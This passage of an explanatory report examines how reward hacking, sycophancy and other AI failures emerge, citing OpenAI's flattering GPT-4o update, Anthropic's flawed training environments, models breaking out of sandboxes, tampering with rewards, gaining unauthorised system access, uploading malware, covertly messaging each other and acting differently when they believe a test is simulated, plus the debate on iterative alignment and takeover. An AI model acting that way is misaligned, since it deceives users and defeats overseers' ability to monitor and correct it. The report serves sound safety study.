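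The initial hack rate is also a poor predictor of which models will go on to hack. *Countdown-Code* fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 example solutions each and varied the share that cheated. In the reinforcement learning that followed, each model began hacking earlier when that share was 10 or 20 per cent than when it was 5 per cent. But models fine-tuned on the same examples all began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model came to cheat on almost every puzzle while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model stayed near zero throughout.

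Some of this difference may come from how readily a model uses an exploit it can find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on one set of coding exploits and tested them on another. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen3 fewer than 5 per cent. Qwen3 8B and 14B also learned to hack very slowly, if at all, when EleutherAI trained them by reinforcement learning on these problems. Yet a 4B model from the same family readily used the run_tests() loophole. Coefficients fitted in one environment, or on one family of models, may therefore be of little use for predicting hacking in another.

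### Estimating hacks too rare to sample

If a developer could measure very small hack rates, SimHack would not need an arbitrary starting value. The developer could also rule out hacks too rare to occur in a run.

EleutherAI tried to measure such rates with importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a second model that hacks more often, then correct for how much more often it does so. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, let the copy write out its reasoning, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. If *m* is the number of attempts, the estimated hack rate on a problem is

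$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where *E* is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the chances that the original model and the copy would write the opening *y*. If the copy writes an opening a thousand times as often as the original would, an exploit that follows it counts as a thousandth of one.

The estimates were far too low while exploits were rare, and they became roughly right only when ordinary sampling would have found the exploits anyway:

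| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 4.5 in 1,000 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

An estimate can exceed 100 per cent because a few attempts with very large weights may dominate the sum. Underestimating the rate is the worst kind of error when deciding whether a run is safe. In a run of 50,000 outputs, the first estimate implies practically no exploits, while the measured rate implies about 15, which is plenty for training to reinforce.

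Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the underlying fault under-coverage, meaning that the second model seldom produces the outputs that usually lead to the event in the original. EleutherAI's second model wrote openings about exploiting the tests, so it missed the accidental exploits that were common early in training.

The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits later became common, but the test was easy. Of the ten combinations of model and exploit type in which exploits stayed rare, eight came from models that had never trained on exploits, so only two tested whether the method can predict which exploits a given model will adopt. EleutherAI also taught the exploits by fine-tuning on examples, so we don't yet know whether the trend would predict hacking that a model discovers through reinforcement learning. The same is largely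 unknown for precursors found by questioning the model.

Other methods estimate the rates of rare outputs more accurately. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. They estimated rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. Their brute-force checks also showed that testing one response per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes answer. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 1.6 per cent of harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but answered 74 per cent at least once when they sampled 10,000 responses to each.

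Yang and colleagues estimated rates as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model towards the rare event while limiting how far it drifted from the original. Their method needs no prior examples of the event, but it needs a description precise enough to train towards. They tested it on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average.

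All of these methods measure a model as it is now. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the far larger number that a model will receive in use, but the model stays the same. Training changes the rates, so a developer would have to feed such an estimate into something like SimHack to forecast onset. Even a good estimate would leave a wide range of possible onset times. In the worked example, the time to onset is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate when hacks are rare, so an estimate that is off by a factor of 16 could put onset at step 1,000 instead of step 16,000, or the reverse.

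## A flattering chatbot update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers had been measuring this behaviour, which they call sycophancy, in weaker models since 2022, and had traced part of it to the human preferences that developers use in training. The update had passed OpenAI's release tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy.

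### Measurements from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models adopt a user's opinions. An invented user gave a short introduction that included a view, then asked a question with two possible answers. For example, Alice, a language researcher, thought her field was making good progress and asked whether the model agreed. The questions covered politics, philosophy and language research and had no correct answer, so the researchers counted how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's view. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that agreement in these tests rose with model size up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human preferences did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

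Wei and colleagues ran the same tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8 per cent between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and a further 10 per cent between 62 and 540 billion. The researchers also tested versions trained to follow instructions on false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every false sum when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept the same sums when the user agreed with them.

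Extra training on examples in which a claim's truth didn't depend on the user's opinion fixed this in the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to accept every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't tell which claims were true. A developer who had tried the training only on the smallest model would have discarded it, even though it worked on all the others.

The trend with size did not hold everywhere. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) reports how OpenAI models trained only to predict text did on one of the 2022 tests. They matched the user's view only slightly more than half the time, whatever their size. Some OpenAI models with further training were clearly sycophantic, but Wei and colleagues mention that ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests. A reader in 2023 could have expected larger chatbots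 to flatter more, or concluded that ordinary product training had already dealt with the problem.

Results from more realistic tasks made the second conclusion hard to defend. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots judged a poem or an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it, and they often gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

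Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences were partly responsible for sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. A language model compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

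The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on such choices, had a similar weakness. The researchers used it to score answers to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

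Optimizing harder against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to repeat a user's mistake, while reinforcement learning made another model more likely to do so. This research identified a pressure towards flattery years before the GPT-4o update, but it did not produce a curve that developers could use to predict how much training on user approval would be too much.

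### A new signal in the reward

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published later the same week, is fuller and describes the training.

ChatGPT's reward combined many signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the chatbot used its memory of a user, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

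An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together make training reinforce flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If ratings make up 15 per cent of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher by 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 points. Each change raises the share of ratings by 6 percentage points. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher by 0.16. With both, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.08, so a gradual change in the reward has reversed which behaviour it favours.

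OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. Neither account reports that the company retrained the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff who examined what went into the update also blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. This adds detail from inside the company but doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

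Later research suggests that how much ratings favor unwarranted agreement depends on who gives them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preference datasets and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. Overall, people's preference for agreeable answers was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset built to represent diverse values across five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down probably resemble the Arena's voters more than they resemble recruited annotators, so optimizing for their ratings may be unusually risky.

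OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some support for suspecting memory. When they placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, so we can't tell from this result how much ChatGPT's memory contributed in April 2025.

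### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. Four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries said users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidate versions and were more likely to come back to it daily.

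The A/B test was a poor check on this failure because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on all of these. A measure closer to the true reward would have assessed whether the answers were honest and good for the user.

OpenAI's expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to supplying that measure. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before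 release. Even by OpenAI's account, the company had a warning and decided that the favourable user data outweighed it, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), a former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI asked what a test would have shown. Earlier research suggests the answer would have depended on the test. Multiple-choice questions had revealed little sycophancy in ChatGPT in 2023, while open-ended conversations revealed plenty in the models behind it. Optimizing against the same reward model also increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. A developer running only one of these tests might have recorded an improvement.

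### Four days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

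Correcting the model after release removed the worst of the flattery, and it happened much faster than the years it had taken for research on sycophancy to reach OpenAI's release tests. It helped that the failure was obvious, that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users who could notice it, and that OpenAI still had an older model to return to.

The rollback restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had received puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

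The flattery therefore seems to have grown over at least two updates and become obvious only with the second. No published measurements trace its growth, but this looks more like gradual onset than threshold onset. The failure looked sudden because the developer had not measured sycophancy in each version. Doing so might have caught it in March.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and we can't tell from the reporting how many of the crises sycophancy caused. Still, if an update harms users, restoring the old model may not undo that harm.

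### The new test becomes part of the reward

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI also changed the training for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy on conversations like those in ordinary use, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64 per cent. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

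The similar falls suggest that GPT-5 did not just learn to handle the test messages. But training on the score makes a low score weaker evidence, because a model could also lower it by flattering in ways the scorer misses. If the same scorer judged the real conversations, those results would miss such flattery too. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a 2025 commentary on the release, calls subtler sycophancy a large improvement in the short term but warns that flattery users don't notice is more dangerous.

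The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix reward hacking that makes their models less usable. This incentive is weaker for flattery, since users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering model.

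### Whether fixes keep pace with training

Users can spot a chatbot that praises a bad business plan, but they can't see a model exploiting a faulty test during training, so the developer has to find that failure. Much of this training takes place in environments, which each include a task, the tools for doing it and an automatic scoring method that may have loopholes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that by spring 2026 "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Anthropic says this happened because it was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that its automated checks flagged.

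Anthropic responded by freezing changes to its production environments for about a month in April while it rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. So the quoted sentence describes a backlog that the company then worked to clear. Anthropic also admits that some flawed environments still escape detection, and that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, which kept other flawed environments in training.

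Correction can work well when the developer notices the signs early. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the training environments.

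Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable, to learn what effects uncorrected loopholes might have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This supports the company's view that its repairs prevented worse behaviour, although Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself.

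The repairs did not prevent all serious failures. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its training environments contributed. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance".

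The same assessment contains evidence of improvement. Anthropic built a simulation of the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cautions that these results may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating that they were in a simulation.

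Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. More reviewers would not necessarily solve this problem. A developer with too many environments can make fewer of them, as Anthropic did for a month, but that does not help if each failure becomes harder to recognise.

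*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) is a broader review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects the problem to worsen. It concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways and that no known remedy is robust to rapid gains in capability. The evidence it cites is mixed on whether more capable models also hack more often. Two of the comparisons generally found that they do, each with an exception for one company's models, while *SpecBench* found less hacking in more capable models. The review also consists largely of published incidents, whose number could grow partly because more people are looking for them.

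One of those incidents is directly relevant to how quickly developers can correct failures. For more than two months in 2026, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system to exchange messages, and later gained administrative control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

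## The dispute over correcting failures as they appear

Some researchers see correction working in episodes like that one, while others see it failing to keep up. Their underlying disagreement, which predates the incident, is about how much developers can learn about stronger AI systems from the failures of weaker ones, and whether anyone will be able to correct the worst failure after seeing it.

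### The case for learning from each system

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI argued for correcting failures as they appear. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, earlier systems are only practice, and a developer should treat each of them with more caution than its abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, accused it of "rewriting history" about that launch (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

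1. AI systems improve in steps small enough for each system to resemble the one before.
2. Theory and laboratory tests can't anticipate every failure, so some failures will appear only in use.
3. Those failures will be visible, and mild enough for developers to correct.
4. Developers therefore make the next system safe by studying and correcting the current one.

OpenAI's conclusion depends on the premise about mild failures, though the company doesn't state it outright. OpenAI would make exceptions if a model's risks became unacceptable, by testing it in a secure setting, restricting it to trusted users, or releasing only its outputs. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It suggests keeping the reward model strong relative to the model in training. This fits the story-writing experiments, where the early peaks came when the policy was at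 least as large as its judge.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended experiments on weaker systems in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend.) Christiano concedes that powerful AI systems may well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly, and that developers must get alignment right on the first try at which failure would be fatal. But he argues that they can learn about alignment before then. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't answer, and standards for understanding a model's internals that they can't meet, so they have plenty to work on before any system is dangerous.

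He gives several reasons to expect that work to carry over. Developers keep training as capability rises, rather than applying a method designed for a weak system to a vastly stronger one. He also expects AI systems to contribute to alignment research well before they become catastrophically dangerous, so correction could speed up along with everything else. He doubts that a system would conceal its abilities until it was ready to cause trouble. Training favours systems that do impressive things, so before any AI can build molecular machinery, another will have done something slightly less impressive.

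The last of these reasons is strongest for abilities that developers ask for. Nobody rewards a coding model for showing that it could fool the tests undetected, so the same pressure won't necessarily reveal that ability.

Christiano's most important concession is that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. OpenAI's flattering chatbot update is a small example, since the users in its trial preferred the flawed version. He concludes that the highest-level questions will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. His claim that experiments can teach developers what they need to know could hold even if developers fail to act on it.

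### The case that iteration fails where it matters most

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he uses this premise to argue for a conclusion about research priorities.

1. If developers can see an AI system's problems and iterate on them, they can probably fix them, and humanity probably survives.
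2. Most futures in which AI kills everyone are therefore futures in which iteration has broken down.
3. People who want to reduce that risk should concentrate on the ways it can break down.

Someone could share OpenAI's optimism about iteration and still accept Wentworth's priorities, because even an unlikely breakdown can account for most of the risk. Suppose iteration works in 90 per cent of possible futures and breaks down in the other 10 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent where it works and 50 per cent where it breaks down. The total chance of catastrophe is then 5.9 per cent, and about 85 per cent of that comes from the futures where iteration breaks down.

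Prioritizing research on the hard cases also requires assuming that effort spent on them achieves about as much as effort spent on the easier ones. This is doubtful, because research without feedback is slow in most fields. Christiano focuses on hard cases in his own work but thinks much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in the easier ones.

Wentworth mentions two familiar ways iteration can fail, a sudden jump in capability and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive, but he spends more time on ordinary ones. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they write programs that fail silently. Customers have as many problems as before, but the executive can no longer see them. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, even with weak models, because it favours problems that raters overlook.

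He considers the objection that companies create such incentives all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that companies do hide problems until a disaster exposes them, and that humanity survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. This is a good reason to expect hidden problems. But in the world he describes, people also learned from many disasters because those disasters were survivable, and the case for iteration assumes that future ones will be too.

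Other failures can go unnoticed even when nothing has an incentive to hide them. In one of Wentworth's examples, a person asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. In another, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but it caused harm that no laboratory trial of an engine would have revealed and that became apparent only after decades of widespread use.

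Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the essay that Christiano was answering, makes a stronger claim about where iteration stops.

1. Developers can safely test and correct only systems that are too weak to kill everyone.
2. Some failures won't appear in those systems, or will return in stronger ones after a fix.
3. In a strong enough system, the first serious failure would leave nobody to correct it.
4. Alignment methods must therefore work on such a system the first time, although developers have tested them only on weaker ones.

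Yudkowsky acknowledges that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but doubts that it will be enough. One failure he expects to appear late is an AI changing its behaviour to look better aligned than it is. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, he reasons, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will not appear until superintelligence exists. He offers the assumption that the problem is average as a guess made in ignorance, so his estimate is not evidence of how many failures appear late.

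Christiano's best reply is that researchers can study deception in advance by deliberately creating it in weaker systems. He argues that they must solve deception to succeed at all, and that once they have, they can look for the other problems. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply, writing that creating problems early helps to the extent that researchers forecast all of them, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real problems.

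That standard may be right for judging whether a system is safe, but it is too strict for judging whether experiments are useful. If there were five independent problems, each with a 20 per cent chance of proving fatal, solving one beforehand would raise the chance of surviving all five from 33 to 41 per cent. Yudkowsky would answer that the problems aren't independent, because he expects a fast gain in capability to break many safeguards at once.

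### Small steps across a dangerous gap

The 2025 and 2026 versions of the argument mostly concern whether gradual progress removes the need to align a vastly smarter system in one step. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) proposes that each generation of AI systems would align the next, which would be only slightly more capable. On this view, the task need not get much harder, because the systems doing the checking improve along with those they check.

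A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives the standard answer, which is that developers at some point move from situations where they can observe a failure and learn from it to one where the failure kills them. Moving gradually between those situations "does not change the need to generalize across them". On this view, smaller steps mean that each lesson has to generalize less far, but nobody will have tested the first system that could kill everyone in a situation where it could do so.

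A small increase in capability can also cause a large change in behaviour, as happened when the simulated traffic networks stopped merging. The risk of losing alignment also accumulates over successive generations. If each generation independently had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance of alignment lasting through 50 generations would be about 61 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it would be about 95 per cent. The proposal therefore depends on errors being very rare or on later generations correcting them.

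*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, distrust safe tests. In their example, you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that fooling an AI into believing it has real power tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled. That makes the result weaker evidence about a stronger system, though the developer would still learn something important if the weak AI seized its fake opportunity.

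In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to sending probes into space. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked and accumulated over eleven months of flight, a buildup that ground tests had not reproduced. NASA had planned for correcting mistakes after launch on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so engineers could send no further corrections.

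Several people who replied to the 2026 essay did not dispute that there will be a first critical try. The alignment researcher Sam Marks accepts that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but argues that work with less capable systems can lower that chance substantially, depending on how much time developers have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Another commenter called the dispute quantitative and thought the essay did nothing to establish how much transfers. This seems right, because the failures of space probes are evidence that careful people can prepare well and still fail, but we can't use them to estimate how much of what developers learn from one language model will hold for the next.

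*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers only need alignment methods to carry over from one recent model to the next, not all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. It reports no sign yet of the sharp jump in capability that Yudkowsky predicted, even though AI systems were already heavily used in AI research. A critic replied under the post that developers' checks for misalignment rely on models being demonstrably unable to hide it, and that this is becoming less reliable as models improve. If so, a series of clean results could mean either that the models were safe or that the checks had stopped working.

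An incident at OpenAI fits what both sides expected, so it doesn't settle the dispute. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for iterative deployment, and the incident does show that failures at this level of capability were recoverable. It also shows that a model can pass its developer's tests and then misbehave in use, as Yudkowsky would predict.

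Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for offering a theory that nobody can test. Christiano had complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky made too few predictions to be judged on. The complaint is fair if mild failures and clean tests both count as evidence of a coming disaster. But the danger could still be real, since some failures may give no sign in weak systems. A better response is to separate the reasons a test might give no sign, because different evidence bears on each.

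### Three ways a small-scale test can mislead

A failure may require an ability that the small model lacks. The coding models, for example, cheated often only at larger sizes. This ability includes being able to discover a behavior during training, since the small traffic networks never found the simple trick of stopping on the ramp.

Evidence about this kind of failure has to come from stronger systems, or from models of several sizes trained in the same way. Developers can sample from a larger model before its reinforcement learning starts, and look for precursors while it trains. If failures in many different tasks had precursors that grew steadily with model size, that would support the case for iteration. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if failures repeatedly appeared with no precursor that anyone could find, even in hindsight.

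Even these methods would miss one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that could really defeat its creators. No weaker system has that option, so developers can only imitate the situation. They can still study whether models behave differently when they believe an opportunity is real, and whether that difference grows with capability.

In other cases the failure is already present in the small model, but the measure doesn't detect it. OpenAI's trial of its flattering update had this weakness because it measured users' approval. Larger samples don't help, because a judge that rates one deceptive answer highly will rate others like it highly too. Training against the measure can make the problem worse, because, as Yudkowsky argues, penalising the bad thoughts that a detector catches also favours ones that are harder to detect.

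The useful evidence here comes from a second measure whose mistakes differ from the first's, such as experts reading the outputs closely or a fuller set of tests not used in training. Developers can also plant a known flaw in a model and see whether their ordinary tests find it. Anthropic's model trained on exploitable environments would be suitable for this. If a test misses planted flaws, a clean result from it provides little reassurance, but finding them shows only that the test can catch flaws somebody thought to plant.

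Finally, the first visible failure may be too harmful to learn from, and even a perfectly accurate test may come too late. A failure could destroy the means of correction or, like leaded petrol, do decades of harm before anyone connects the harm to its cause. Developers therefore need evidence about the damage a failure could do and whether they could undo it. They can rehearse shutting a system down and restoring an old version, check that the failure itself couldn't disable those steps, and give a new system little access at first so that an early mistake stays small. Records of near misses would also help by showing whether mild incidents usually come before severe ones of the same kind.

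Direct evidence about the worst cases may never be available. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, reward hacking and autonomous replication. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They suggest that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could achieve a high rating, because doing so would require creating the danger. They graded the overall evidence for loss of control, which covers systems available up to mid-2025, as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

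Given this review, Yudkowsky can't cite a realistic experiment in which an AI takes over, nor can OpenAI cite one showing that its corrections would stop an AI that tried to.

### What a clean test is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much reassurance a developer should take from a small-scale test that finds nothing. Suppose the developer starts with a 40 per cent chance that the larger system has no failure, a 40 per cent chance of a gradual failure, and a 20 per cent chance of a failure past a threshold beyond the tested range. The test misses a gradual failure one time in ten. It always misses the threshold kind, and it never raises a false alarm. The chance of a clean result is then

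$$0.40 + (0.40 \times 0.1) + 0.20 = 0.64.$$

Dividing each term by 0.64 gives the probabilities after a clean result.

| | Before the test | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 40% | 62.5% |
| Gradual failure | 40% | 6.25% |
| Threshold failure | 20% | 31.25% |

The total risk falls from 60 to 37.5 per cent, so the test was well worth running. But five-sixths of the remaining risk is of the kind the test can't detect. The threshold failure is also more likely than before, because the test has nearly ruled out one of the two alternatives to it.

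How far the risk falls depends on what the developer believed at the start. In each row below, the total risk before the test is again 60 per cent, and only its make-up differs.

| Gradual failure, before | Threshold failure, before | Total risk after a clean result | Share of remaining risk from threshold failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1% | 14.7% | 14% |
| 55% | 5% | 20.8% | 48% |
| 40% | 20% | 37.5% | 83% |
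| 20% | 40% | 51.2% | 95% |
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

This helps explain why years of experiments haven't ended the dispute. An optimist might give threshold failure 5 per cent and a pessimist 40 per cent, while both put the total risk at 60 per cent. If they see the same clean test and both reason correctly, the optimist will then put the total risk at about 21 per cent and the pessimist at about 51 per cent. They now disagree about the total risk because they already disagreed about how much of that risk the test could detect.

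With the original 40–40–20 split, a clean result raises the expected harm of deploying the system uncorrected whenever a threshold failure is more than three times as bad as a gradual one. For example, if a gradual failure has a harm of 1 and a threshold failure has a harm of 10, the expected harm is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 before the test and about 3.2 after a clean result. The test is still useful because a developer who finds a gradual failure can correct it, but a clean result isn't automatically a reason to loosen a limit.

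That odd result depends on assuming that the two failures are mutually exclusive. If a system could have both, and the two were independent, a clean test would leave the chance of a threshold failure unchanged at 20 per cent. The test doesn't reduce that chance under either assumption.

Running the same test again adds little. If its errors were independent of the first test's, a second clean result would cut the probability of gradual failure to 0.7 per cent and the total risk to 33.8 per cent. More repetitions could not bring the total below 33.3 per cent, because a clean result is certain under both "no failure" and "threshold failure", so their odds stay at two to one. In practice the errors would not be independent. If the first test missed a gradual failure, a second test with the same small model and the same questions would probably miss it too.

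The developer would do better with a different test, even a much poorer one. Suppose sampling from the larger model reveals a threshold failure only half the time and gives no information about gradual failure. If this test also finds no failure, the total risk falls from 37.5 to 25.9 per cent, about three times the reduction from repeating the original test, which catches nine in ten gradual failures.
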